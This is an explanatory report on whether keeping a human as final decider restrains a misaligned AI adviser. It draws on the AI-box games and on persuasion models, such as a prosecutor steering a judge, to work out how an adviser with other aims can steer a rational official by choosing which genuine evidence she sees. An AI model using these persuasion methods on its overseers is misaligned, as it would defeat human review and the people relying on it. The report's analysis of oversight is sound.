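# Persuasion by AI advisers: does leaving the final decision to a human remain a safety measure as AI grows more capable?

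## What is an advisory role meant to protect against?

An AI system has an advisory role when it can inform or recommend but a person makes the decision. Governments already use AI this way, and people who worry about advanced AI have long proposed it as a safety measure because, whatever is wrong with the system, a person decides whether to act on its output. It is unclear how much protection this gives once the system knows far more than the person and may be working toward something the person does not want.

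The UK Home Office uses a simple advisory tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which applies a set of rules to immigration records and recommends the next action that staff might consider. An official then accepts or rejects the recommendation. The Home Office told the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, that staff have no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and that it encourages them to reject any that look inappropriate (*Decision notice*, 2024). It also said that an accepted recommendation has no effect until someone enters it in the main casework system. On this account, a person can stop a bad recommendation either when reviewing it or before entering it in that system.

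Campaigners give a different account of the same Home Office tool. According to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025), which summarises a formal complaint to the ICO, officials must justify a rejection in writing but not an acceptance, and they have longer to revise a rejection. A second Home Office tool, which helps to review the GPS tagging of migrants, only lets reviewers accept or reject its recommendations. Both accounts can be true, because officials may be free to reject a recommendation even if rejecting it takes more work than accepting it.

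IPIC illustrates the advisory arrangement but not its danger, because it follows fixed rules and involves no training. The danger arises when the same official is advised instead by a system that learned its behaviour and has aims of its own. This report calls that system the adviser and the official the decider (economists, whose models come later, say "sender" and "receiver"). An AI has an aim, in the sense used here, when its training or design pushes its outputs toward some result, whether or not it has feelings about that result. The adviser is misaligned if its aims differ from the decider's, slightly or completely. In a slight case, the developer might have rewarded the system for closing files, while the official wants them closed correctly. The two agree on most files. In an extreme case, the system pursues a goal to which the official is only an obstacle or a means.

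If such a system could act directly, it would pursue its aims on every file at once. Under advice-only deployment, a human must approve every consequential action, so the official can refuse a recommendation. She can also ask a colleague or a different AI, or wait, since a month's delay may reveal facts that expose a bad recommendation. But she can refuse sensibly only if she has some reason to doubt that particular recommendation, she can wait only if the case isn't urgent, and a second opinion helps only if it doesn't rely on the first.

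Institutions already rely on human review as a safeguard. An opinion piece, *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026), objects that the US Department of Homeland Security avoids classing AI tools as high-risk on the ground that a human reviews the output. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took a stricter view in September 2026, writing that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement and that a reviewer must have enough information and independence to reach their own view. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) adds that the reviewer must also have permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

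### Boxes, oracles and tools

The earliest form of the idea was to build the AI in a "box", sealed hardware that let it exchange only text with its programmers, and to let it out once they were convinced it was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, objected that a mind much better than ours would talk the programmers into letting it out. In 2002 he set up a role-play to make the point.

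In two games, Yudkowsky played the AI, and a volunteer who could not imagine being persuaded played the gatekeeper. They typed in a private channel for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper held out, Yudkowsky would pay him $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. The only other thing the players agreed on beforehand was secrecy, but Yudkowsky says he also chose not to offer real-world bribes or try to trick the gatekeeper into typing the words of release. Both gatekeepers let him out. The players kept the conversations secret, so outsiders do not know what worked. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky described three more games against people who had offered him stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won one, lost two and then stopped playing. Justin Corwin won many, but not all, of the similar games he ran, according to the Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*.

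Three wins in five games by a human player, with the transcripts withheld, cannot show how persuadable people are in general. Yudkowsky had called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The rules he wrote after the second game, as a guide for later ones, are more instructive than the score. Under them the gatekeeper may not consult friends, and if he asks for a week to think, the game skips ahead a week and the conversation continues. The written rules therefore remove delay and second opinions, and test only whether the gatekeeper can keep refusing. But the gatekeeper knows the right answer before the game starts, which makes his task easier than that of an official who is listening to an adviser in order to find it out. The rules also deny the AI a win if the gatekeeper merely accepts a complicated blueprint that a real AI could use to escape, even though supplying plans for other people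 to carry out is very close to an adviser's ordinary work.

This kind of influence, through the content of answers, was already part of the debate about "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. (LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.) *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". The exception matters because an answer changes what its reader believes, and then what she does. A system with aims can therefore choose answers for their effects, just as it would choose actions. The paper examines physical isolation, ways of restricting what the system is motivated to do, and the psychological weaknesses an oracle could exploit in the people around it. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially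 dangerous.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought this debate had assumed the wrong kind of machine. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of the organisation where Yudkowsky worked, Karnofsky (2012) used Google Maps as his model of the alternative. It scores possible routes, displays the best one, and lets a user who dislikes it change the settings. In Karnofsky's account, such a program first calculates which action would do best on some measure, given a fixed set of data. An "agent" then carries out that action, whereas a "tool" displays it with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Neither step instructs the tool to get the user to do anything, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect the display to be deceptive. As he read the literature, an oracle was a confined agent, while a tool has nothing to escape from.

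Yudkowsky replied the same year that the display step conceals a hard problem. A search through billions of possibilities does not automatically produce a summary that a person can read, so something has to select what to tell her, by some standard. If the standard is how accurate her beliefs end up, the system may favour statements that make themselves true. Yudkowsky adapted an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The system answers that he will inevitably die of it soon, and he despairs and ends his life, which eliminates the disease at no cost. If the standard is instead how good the final outcome is, a false statement that leads to a good outcome will score well.

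Karnofsky's argument depends on whether anything selects the output for its effect on the reader. It holds for a route planner, where nothing does. Developers train today's language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, so their output is selected this way. This is still far from showing that a given model has aims opposed to its user's. How likely such aims are is a separate dispute, and is not estimated below. The question here is how much a human's final decision can restrain an adviser that is assumed to have the wrong aims.

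### What a recommendation should do to a belief

Answering this question requires a measure of how much a recommendation should change the listener's belief. Suppose an official reviews proposals and knows from experience that 20 in every 100 are good. Before she hears anything about a particular proposal, she gives it a 0.2 probability of being good. This is her prior, written *p*. Her adviser recommends 90% of the good proposals and 15% of the bad ones. Out of 100 proposals, it will recommend 18 of the 20 good ones and 12 of the 80 bad ones, so a recommendation should raise her probability to 18/30, or 0.6. This is her posterior.

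The general formula is Bayes' rule. If *a* is the chance of a recommendation when the proposal is good, and *b* the chance of one when it is bad, then

posterior = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.6.

Whether 0.6 is high enough to sign depends on the stakes. If a good approval gains her *G*, a bad one loses her *L*, and a refusal gains or loses nothing, she does best to approve when her posterior is above *t* = *L*/(*G* + *L*). When *G* and *L* are equal, *t* is 0.5 and she signs. If *L* is three times *G*, *t* is 0.75 and she refuses.

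Now suppose the adviser favors approval, recommending every good proposal and 40% of the bad ones. It makes 52 recommendations, 20 of them for good proposals, and the posterior falls to about 0.38. At *t* = 0.5 she should no longer sign, although the words on her screen are the same as before. Her decision depends on *b*, the rate at which the adviser recommends bad proposals. The economic models often assume a Bayesian decider, who knows what process produced the evidence, updates by this rule and takes her best action. A real official may have only a vague idea of *b*, and a misaligned adviser has an incentive to keep it vague.

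### Two ways to measure the protection

The steering ratio and the advisory margin, two terms coined for this reference, measure how much the human choice is worth. The steering ratio is the adviser's gain from advising divided by its gain from acting directly, with both gains measured against what happens without the adviser. A ratio of 1 means the adviser gains as much by advising as by acting, and a ratio of 0 means it gains nothing by advising. The advisory margin is what the decider gains by keeping the decision, calculated as her expected payoff when the AI advises minus her expected payoff when the AI acts.

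The margin need not shrink when the ratio rises, because the adviser and the decider may care about different things. Suppose a procurement officer has 100 contracts on her desk, all bad for her employer, and would approve none of them without the AI's advice. Ninety-five would cost her employer £1,000 each, and the other five £200,000 each. The AI gains one point for each contract she approves, regardless of the size of the loss.

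| What happens | Adviser's gain | Employer's loss | Steering ratio | Advisory margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI acts and approves everything | 100 | £1,095,000 | | |
| The AI advises; she stops only the five costly contracts | 95 | £95,000 | 0.95 | £1,000,000 |
| The AI advises; she stops only the 95 cheap ones | 5 | £1,000,000 | 0.05 | £95,000 |

If the official catches the five costly contracts, she still prevents more than nine-tenths of her employer's loss, even though nearly all of the adviser's recommendations go through. The opposite could happen if the small losses were easy to see and the large ones were hidden in the small print. She would then block 95 of 100 recommendations and appear vigilant, but prevent very little of the loss. A high refusal rate therefore doesn't show that the official is preventing much loss unless we also know which recommendations she refused.

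The margin compares advising with acting and leaves out the option of having no AI. The officer who stops the five costly contracts has a margin of £1,000,000, yet her employer would be £95,000 better off if she had never consulted the adviser. With an aligned AI the margin can be negative, since an official who rejects some of its correct recommendations does worse than the AI would have done alone. The margin in this example also excludes the reviewers' wages, which matter in practice. An IT official at the US Agriculture Department has said that cuts make it untenable to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

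### What "more capable" can mean

An adviser can become more capable by being better informed, predicting people better, or producing more material, and it can improve in one of these ways without improving in the others. A weather model's forecasts, for example, may become much more accurate without the model becoming any better at predicting the people who read them.

Better information makes an aligned adviser more worth following, but it also gives a misaligned one more true facts to choose from, and widens the gap between the information the adviser has and what the human decision-maker can check. A system that is good at predicting people might have no more information about the files than the official it advises, and still predict which of two accurate summaries will get her signature, or at what hour she stops reading the annexes. A system that can write fifty pages in support of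 every recommendation and answer every objection can wear down a reader who would have noticed the flaws in any single page. The same system may also supply the official's second opinion, if the colleague she asks consults it.

Wording that carries no evidence does not change a Bayesian decision-maker's beliefs, and neither does repeating the same report. An adviser can steer her only by choosing what evidence she sees.

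## How far can an AI steer a fully rational person whose aims it does not share?

An adviser can steer a fully rational person by choosing what evidence to show her, even if she knows the adviser is doing this and discounts the evidence accordingly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both reason perfectly.

### The prosecutor and the judge

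The prosecutor wants to convict every defendant, guilty or not. The judge wants correct verdicts and considers a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence (*t* = 0.5). Both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty (*p* = 0.3). The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The law requires him to report the results truthfully and in full, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

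Without any evidence, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts the 30 guilty defendants. The prosecutor does best with something blunter, which incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and clears the other 40. An incriminating result then means a 30-in-60 chance of guilt. That just meets the judge's threshold, and she convicts 60 defendants in every 100. She knows that half of these people are innocent, and that the prosecutor picked his tests to get this outcome. It makes no difference, because in each incriminating case convicting is still as good a bet as acquitting. (If she broke ties the other way, he could incriminate 29 innocent people instead of 30 and get 59 convictions.)

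The prosecutor never clears a guilty defendant, because that would lose him a conviction. He also gains nothing from evidence stronger than the judge needs, since she convicts just as surely when guilt is 50% likely as when it is 90% likely. He therefore lets the evidence implicate some innocent defendants too, up to the point where she is barely willing to convict. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a car salesman who works the same way. He tells some customers frankly that a car is not for them, which makes the others just willing enough to buy.

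If the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example gave the verdict himself, he would convict all 100 defendants, 30 of whom are guilty. They do not consider this case, but the result follows from their numbers.

| What happens | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The judge rules without evidence | 0 | 70 |
| The judge rules with full evidence | 30 | 100 |
| The judge rules after the prosecutor's best investigation | 60 | 70 |
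| The prosecutor rules | 100 | 30 |

The steering ratio is therefore 0.6, and the advisory margin is 0.4 correct verdicts per case. The judge's right to decide denies the prosecutor two-fifths of what he could have gained and prevents 40 wrong verdicts per 100 cases. But although the investigation is informative, the prosecutor gets all the benefit, and the judge is right no more often than if she had never heard from him.

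### A ceiling and a floor

The 60% comes from a general limit. Evidence raises the decider's probability in some cases and lowers it in others, but across all cases her posteriors must average out to her prior. However the prosecutor sorts his 100 defendants into piles, 30 of them are guilty. Now suppose that a decider approves a share *A* of the proposals she sees. Her posterior is at least *t* for each one she approves, and it can't be below zero for the rest, so the average is at least *A* × *t*. Since the average is also *p*,

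*A* × *t* ≤ *p*, and therefore *A* ≤ *p*/*t*.

This limit holds whenever *p* is below *t*, meaning that she would refuse without evidence. An adviser reaches the limit by recommending every good proposal and a share *p*(1 − *t*)/(*t*(1 − *p*)) of the bad ones. For the prosecutor, that share is 3/7, or 30 of the 70 innocent defendants. An AI that wanted every proposal approved would get all of them if it could act directly, so *p*/*t* is also the highest steering ratio it can reach by advising.

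The adviser must supply at least *L*/*G* good approvals for every bad one it slips in, where *L* is the loss from a bad approval and *G* is the gain from a good one. If the loss is nine times the gain, it must supply at least nine good approvals for every bad one.

There is also a floor under the decider. She could always ignore the evidence and do what she would have done anyway, so evidence whose origin she understands cannot leave her worse off, in expectation, than no evidence. In the courtroom the prosecutor pushes her right down to this floor. If refusing everything is her default, the floor is a payoff of zero. An AI that approved everything would give her *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* per proposal, so keeping the decision is worth at least

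(1 − *p*)*L* − *pG* = (*G* + *L*)(*t* − *p*).

For the judge, *G* and *L* are both 1, so the formula gives 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, as in the table. The floor covers only what the decider herself counts. Of every 100 defendants, 30 innocent people go to prison, and the judge considers this exactly offset by the imprisonment of 30 guilty ones.

Neither formula depends on the adviser's capability. Suppose that one proposal in 100 is good and the official wants to be 90% sure before she approves one (*p* = 0.01, *t* = 0.9). She then approves at most 0.01/0.9, or about 1.1%, of proposals. Out of 10,000, that is at most 111, of which about 11 are bad. Even an adviser that knew everything and could predict her every reaction could not get more than 111 approved. Eleven bad approvals might still be too many if a single one could be ruinous, though an official who knew that would set *t* far above 0.9.

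Capability still matters below the ceiling. Suppose the prosecutor's best available test incriminates 80% of the guilty and 40% of the innocent. An incriminating result then means a 24-in-52 chance of guilt, about 46%, so he gets no convictions. Better tests would let him raise that number from zero to 60, but further improvement would not help him.

The ceiling is low only when *p* is far below *t*. With *p* = 0.45 and *t* = 0.5, it is 90%. If *p* is above *t*, the decider approves without hearing anything, and an AI that wants approval only has to keep quiet. Her veto then gives no protection against that AI, because every proposal is approved, just as it would be if the AI made the decision. The protection in this model therefore comes from a decider who refuses by default and needs a lot of convincing. An office where most proposals are good, and where people have come to expect that,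 has much less protection.

Kamenica and Gentzkow solve the general problem, with any number of options, using a method economists call concavification. They plot the adviser's payoff against the decider's belief. For the prosecutor, the graph is a step: the payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1, a conviction, from 0.5 up. Imagine a string pulled tight over the top of the graph. It rises in a straight line from zero to the edge of the step, then runs flat. Its height at the prior is the highest average payoff the adviser can get, which is 0.6 for the prosecutor's prior of 0.3. The method works because evidence splits one belief into several that average back to it, and the average payoff from two beliefs lies on the straight line joining their points on the graph. Some investigation can produce any such split, so the adviser can reach the string's height but not exceed it.

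No choice of evidence helps the adviser where the string lies on the graph. For example, suppose an AI wants a budget to be as high as possible, and the official it advises moves the budget in exact proportion to her belief. The graph is then a straight line, the string touches it everywhere, and the AI gains nothing on average by slanting the evidence. The prosecutor was able to gain because the graph had a step, and a yes-or-no approval, the usual form of human review, always has one.

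When a person chooses from a range of options, an adviser may do best to reveal either everything or nothing. In another of Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples, a lobbyist can fund a study for a politician who picks a policy from a range. The lobbyist does best to fund a study that reveals everything if his preferred policy depends strongly enough on the facts, and to fund no study if it depends on them only weakly. Real industry-funded studies often look slanted instead. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest one possible explanation, which is that the intended audience is not fully rational.

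### What the limits depend on

The ceiling and the floor hold only if the decider's prior is correct, she knows how the adviser produced the evidence, and the adviser can't change her options or the downsides of those options for her. The courtroom example shows how much each condition matters (the calculations are this report's, not Kamenica and Gentzkow's).

If the judge's prior is wrong, the evidence can leave her worse off than she would be without it. For example, she might believe that 30% of defendants are guilty when the true figure is 10%. Of every 100 defendants, the same investigation now incriminates 10 guilty people and about 39 innocent ones, and she convicts them all. She is right in about 61 cases, whereas she would have been right in 90 if she had acquitted everyone.

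A mistake about the method can do even more damage. If the judge thinks the investigation incriminates 3/7 of innocent defendants when it actually incriminates all of them, she convicts every defendant, and the prosecutor has as much power as if he gave the verdicts himself.

The adviser can also make it more burdensome to say no. Suppose a right verdict is worth 1 more to the judge than a wrong one, and the paperwork and trouble of an acquittal reduce her payoff by 0.4. The probability of guilt at which she convicts then falls from 0.5 to 0.3. This equals her prior, so she convicts everyone without any evidence. According to Privacy International, Home Office officials have to give a written justification only when they reject a recommendation. That is a similar burden, and it leads a rational official to accept some recommendations that she would otherwise refuse.

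Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that even a little extra information of her own would be valuable to the judge when she is about to convict, because she is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting. How much it helps depends on whether the prosecutor expects it. Suppose she has a check that clears 20% of the innocent defendants she uses it on and none of the guilty. If he doesn't expect it, it saves 6 of the 30 innocent people she would otherwise convict per 100 defendants. If he does, he incriminates 37.5 innocent people instead of 30, her check clears a fifth of them, and she still convicts 30 innocent people alongside the 30 guilty. On these numbers, a check that he expects doesn't reduce his convictions until it clears more than four-sevenths of the innocent.

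Conversely, Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if persuasion systematically harms the people being persuaded in the real world, limited rationality may be part of the reason. Faulty updating needs separate treatment. But even a perfect reasoner can lack an adviser who must report honestly, which the judge had.

### Claims that nobody can check

The assumption that a persuader reports findings honestly is roughly right for a prosecutor. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruling that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. They also mention drug trials, whose sponsors have to register the design before they collect any data. An AI that recommends "approve" is often under no such requirement. Its recommendation can therefore be what economists call cheap talk, a claim that the speaker can make without effort or penalty and that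 the listener cannot check.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, in their model, an adviser never gains more from any other kind of communication than from evidence, so *p*/*t* is also a ceiling on cheap talk. Suppose the prosecutor runs no tests and just tells the judge which defendants are guilty. If she convicted on his word, he would say "guilty" every time, so she learns nothing from it and acquits everyone. The steering ratio drops from 0.6 to 0, although the prosecutor knows as much as before and has more freedom in what he says. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* of his MIT course that cheap talk is uninformative in this way whenever an adviser always wants the same one of two actions.

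This is reassuring about advice-only deployment only if the adviser's aims are completely one-sided. Wolitzky gives an example, due to Chakraborty and Harbaugh, of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller earns the same from either sale, so he has no reason to lie about which good is better, and the buyer can believe him. If the value of each good and the value of buying nothing are all equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the seller's honest ranking raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, an AI that wanted an official to hire a contractor, and did not mind which one, could make a hire more likely by ranking the candidates honestly.

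An adviser can convey more information when its aims are close to the decider's. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the classic analysis. Its simplest case fits an official setting a budget. The right amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, in millions of pounds. The AI knows the right amount and wants her to spend that plus *b*, where *b* now stands for the AI's bias rather than its rate of false recommendations. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the budget and the amount that side wants.

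The official cannot believe an exact figure from the AI, because it would add *b* if she took its figures at face value, and more if she subtracted *b*. She can believe a vaguer report. With *b* = 0.1, for example, the AI can tell her whether the right amount is below or above 0.3, and she then sets the budget at the middle of that range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". When the right amount is exactly 0.3, the AI prefers a budget of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it is indifferent between them. It prefers 0.15 when the right amount is lower than 0.3 and 0.65 when it is higher, so it has no reason to lie.

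The AI can name more ranges when its bias *b* is smaller. Each range is 4*b* wider than the one below it, because an adviser that wants more money is more believable when it asks for less. The AI can name at most *N* ranges, where *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. Crawford and Sobel proved that rational communication in this setting always takes the form of such ranges, however many messages are available.

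### When it costs more to keep the decision

If the AI set the budget itself it would always overshoot by *b*, and the official's loss would be *b*². If it advises, her expected loss is the uncertainty that remains within the ranges, which works out at

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

Without an adviser, she would choose 0.5 and lose 1/12 (0.0833) on average. The figures below were calculated for this report from these formulas. They use the most informative set of ranges that each bias allows.

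| Bias *b* | Ranges *N* | Her loss if the AI acts | Her loss if it advises | Advisory margin | Steering ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | −0.0032 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0100 | 0.0308 | −0.0208 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.0900 | 0.0833 | +0.0067 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 | +0.1667 | 0 |

At a bias of 0.1, the official loses three times as much by keeping the decision as by handing it to the AI. The AI would overspend slightly every time, but it would act on an exact figure that it cannot credibly tell her. At 0.3, it can't credibly tell her anything, so she ignores it and chooses 0.5, which is slightly better for her than letting the AI decide. At 0.5, keeping the decision protects her a great deal. The two options are equally good for her at a bias of about 0.29. In this example, she does better to let the AI act whenever it can tell her anything she would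 believe.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that, in general, a boss should hand over control to a better-informed subordinate as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to her own uncertainty. The AI's capability matters because of that last condition. If the bias stays at 0.3 but the right budget can lie anywhere between 0 and 2, the AI knows more that the official does not. Her loss from letting it act is still 0.09, but her loss from taking its advice is now about 0.173, so the advisory margin has gone from slightly positive to clearly negative. For a given bias, then, the official loses more by keeping the AI in an advisory role as the gap in knowledge widens.

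Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically lowers the boss's payoff unless the conflict is extreme. This is directly relevant to accept-or-reject systems like the Home Office's, but it does not justify removing the official. Dessein's boss knows how biased her subordinate is, so the result leaves out the benefit of keeping a veto in case the bias turns out to be extreme.

Yes-or-no decisions follow a different pattern. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, studied an official with no information of her own and an adviser who sees an imperfect signal of whether a project is good. The adviser dislikes bad projects as much as she does but gets an extra benefit from good ones, so he sets a lower bar than she would. If this benefit is moderate, she follows every recommendation, and the outcome is the same as if he made the decision. If the benefit is large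 enough and she would have rejected projects without advice, she rejects them all.

Their model allows a large bias before that happens. Suppose that 40% of projects are good and that the official gains 1 from a good project and loses 1 from a bad one. The adviser values a good project at 5, five times as much as she does. With the simple signal that Garfagnini and colleagues use for illustration, he recommends about 73% of projects, while she would accept about 35% if she could see his signal. She still follows his advice every time, because it leaves her about 0.02 per project better off than rejecting everything. Seeing the signal herself would leave her 0.16 better off. His steering ratio is 1, and it stays there until he values a good project at more than 6, when it drops to 0. These figures, too, were calculated for this report.

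So the prosecutor, who wants a conviction every time, gains nothing from unsupported claims. A rational decider's veto stops an adviser like him, whose aims she knows to be extreme. But if the adviser is only moderately biased and mostly agrees with her, the veto changes none of the decisions, and he gets everything he could have got by making them himself.

In *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019) proved that under broad conditions the problem of persuading someone and the problem of delegating to them are equivalent. In the persuasion problem, a principal limits what an agent can find out. In the delegation problem, the agent knows everything and the principal limits what he may choose. The theorem allows either problem to be solved with the tools built for the other. It does not show that an AI gets the same result by advising as by acting, because converting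 one problem into the other swaps the roles of decisions and facts, which changes the payoffs.

They show that limiting an agent's information and limiting his choices lead to different outcomes when the payoffs stay the same. An agent might want to match a number that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If he learns only whether it is above or below 1/3, he picks 2/3 when it is above and 1/6 when it is below. If he knows the number exactly but the principal allows only those two choices, he switches between them at their midpoint, 5/12. So when the number lies between 1/3 and 5/12, he picks 2/3 in the first case and 1/6 in the second. An AI acting freely, with nobody limiting its choices, fits neither arrangement.

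### Where an adviser's power comes from

The prosecutor went from 60 convictions to none when the judge could no longer rely on his reports. Most real advisers fall between these extremes. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies such a case, in which a head of state wants a firm to invest and commissions a report from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm invests 2 units if it is at least 75% sure that the economy is good, nothing if it is at least 75% sure that it is bad, and 1 unit in between. The leader announces in advance how the bank will compile the report. With some probability, called the bank's credibility, the report is compiled as announced. Otherwise, the leader secretly chooses the message.

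With full credibility, the leader commissions a somewhat vague report and gets an average investment of 3/2. If credibility falls to 2/3, a vague report no longer persuades the firm, so the leader has to commission one that fully reveals the state of the economy. After a favourable report, the firm is still 75% sure that the economy is good, even though it knows the leader may have influenced the report, and it invests 2. Investment now averages 4/3. If credibility falls any further, no report can make the firm 75% sure, and the leader gets at most 1 on average, which is what she would get with no report. A leader who could spend the firm's money herself would invest 2 every time, so the steering ratio is 1/2 with full credibility, 1/3 when credibility is 2/3, and 0 as soon as credibility falls below that.

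The firm does best when the bank is only partly credible. Its average profit is 1/4 with a fully credible bank, the same as with no report, but 1/3 when credibility is 2/3, because the leader has to tell the firm more to be believed. A decider can therefore gain from having some doubt about her adviser. The same reasoning applies in the courtroom if the prosecutor can secretly replace the investigation's result in some fraction of cases. By our calculation, he gets no convictions if his reports are genuine less than four-sevenths of the time. Otherwise he still gets his 60, because he can make the official investigation more accurate to compensate.

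Credibility need not come from a law or an independent institution. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, considered a decider who can check only how often the adviser sends each message, as when a university publishes how many students get each grade. They reused the prosecutor's numbers for a car dealer who passes or fails his cars. Thirty per cent of the cars are good, and a buyer needs to be 50% sure that a car is good. If the dealer could bind himself to a grading policy, he would pass 60% of his cars, half of them good, and buyers would take every car that passed. But he would rather keep a good car than a bad one, and he could secretly fail the good cars and pass bad ones in their place without changing the pass rate. Buyers expect him to do this, so they buy nothing.

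A school with the same numbers does persuade employers to hire 60% of its students, because it prefers to place its good students and has no reason to swap them for weak ones. Lin and Liu show that an adviser with no preference about which cases get through is equally believable, because it gains nothing from a swap. The prosecutor is such an adviser, and so would be an AI whose only aim was to get approvals. An office that tracked how often its AI recommended approval, without auditing individual cases, could make such an AI credible enough to reach the *p*/*t* ceiling.

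Even a published rate may be unnecessary if the adviser cannot forge its evidence. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026), the adviser runs experiments in private and shows the decider whichever results it likes. She can verify those results, but she doesn't know how many experiments it ran, so she can't tell what it has left out. Arieli and Stewart prove that the adviser can still do as well as if it had bound itself to full disclosure, provided that it can always run at least one experiment and that the decider has some response that would punish it for departing from the expected pattern. The second condition always holds if the adviser cares only about which action she takes.

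In their example, a company has a new product that is as likely to be good as bad. The customer adopts it only if she is at least 75% sure that it is good, so the ceiling on how often she can be persuaded is 0.5/0.75, or two-thirds. The company uses a test that a good product always passes and a bad one passes 20% of the time. After each test, there is an even chance that it has to stop. It repeats the test for as long as it can and shows the customer a single pass if it gets one. If she knew the test had been run only once, a pass would make her 83% sure. Because she knows there may be failures she hasn't seen, it makes her 75% sure, which is just enough. A good product always gets a pass and a bad one gets a pass a third of the time, so the company sells in two-thirds of all cases and reaches the ceiling using only genuine results. A rule that stops an AI from fabricating evidence, but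 leaves it free to choose which genuine results to present, therefore does not lower this ceiling.

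## What if the decider does not know whether the AI is aligned?

Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge and Dessein's boss both know what their advisers want. An official with an AI adviser usually knows less. She may have good reason to think the system shares her aims, but be unable to rule out that it is working against her. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) asked how a careful person in this position should use advice.

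In Dworczak and Smolin's model, the AI is aligned with probability *q*, and the decider knows *q*. An aligned AI reports exactly what it believes. A misaligned one can report anything, and the decider assumes it will choose the report that hurts her most. This makes it a worse adviser than the prosecutor, who wanted convictions but did not want to harm the judge. Dworczak and Smolin assume the worst because misalignment can take many forms, and any payoff the decider can guarantee herself against a hostile adviser is also guaranteed against any other kind.

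Before hearing anything, she settles on a rule for turning reports into actions. The rule is worth

*q* × (her payoff when every report is true) + (1 − *q*) × (her payoff when every report is the most harmful one),

and she looks for the rule with the highest value. As before, she can't end up worse off on average than with no adviser, but that average covers both kinds of AI. If hers turns out to be hostile, she can end up much worse off.

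### Which reports to take at face value

Dworczak and Smolin prove that the decider's best rule is always to take reports at face value if they fall within a certain set, the trust region. When a report falls outside it, she acts as if the AI had reported a belief on the region's edge, choosing the one whose optimal action would serve her best if the actual report were true.

For a true-or-false statement, the trust region is a range of probabilities around the official's prior. Suppose the statement is equally likely to be true or false, and the AI's honest estimate of its probability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The official must give her own probability, and her loss is the squared difference between that number and the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false). By our calculation from Dworczak and Smolin's formulas, at *q* = 0.7 she should take reports between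 0.39 and 0.61 at face value. If the AI reports 0.95, she should answer 0.61.

To see why, suppose there are 1,000 officials in her position, 700 with an aligned AI and 300 with a hostile one. The aligned AIs send about 274 reports above 0.61, and 80% of the statements in those reports are true. A hostile AI does the most damage by reporting a high number when it thinks the statement is probably false. This happens 150 times, and only 25% of those statements are true. Of the 424 high reports, 61% concern true statements, so a high report supports a probability of only 0.61. If officials reacted more strongly to 0.95 than to 0.8, every hostile AI would send 0.95, which would make that report weaker evidence. Officials can take reports in the middle at face value because a hostile AI has no reason to send them.

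The range widens as *q* rises. The steering ratio in this table measures the harm a hostile AI does, because that harm is the AI's gain. The figures are ours.

| Probability *q* that the AI is aligned | Reports she takes at face value | Steering ratio of a hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.39 to 0.61 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 0.77 |

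Even an official who is 99% sure that her AI is aligned should never let it raise her confidence above 92%. This caution limits how much she gains from the AI's advice. At *q* = 0.7, the advice reduces her average loss only from 0.25 to 0.24, but taking every report at face value would raise it to 0.34.

The range can be asymmetrical. If the decider loses more by underrating a true statement than by overrating a false one, the range shifts towards higher numbers. She already leans towards "true", so a further report at the high end changes her actions only slightly, and a hostile AI has less influence through it.

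### How likely alignment has to be

Advice on a true-or-false question is useless to a cautious decider unless *q* is above one half. Otherwise, a hostile AI can lie often enough to cancel out the information an aligned AI would give her.

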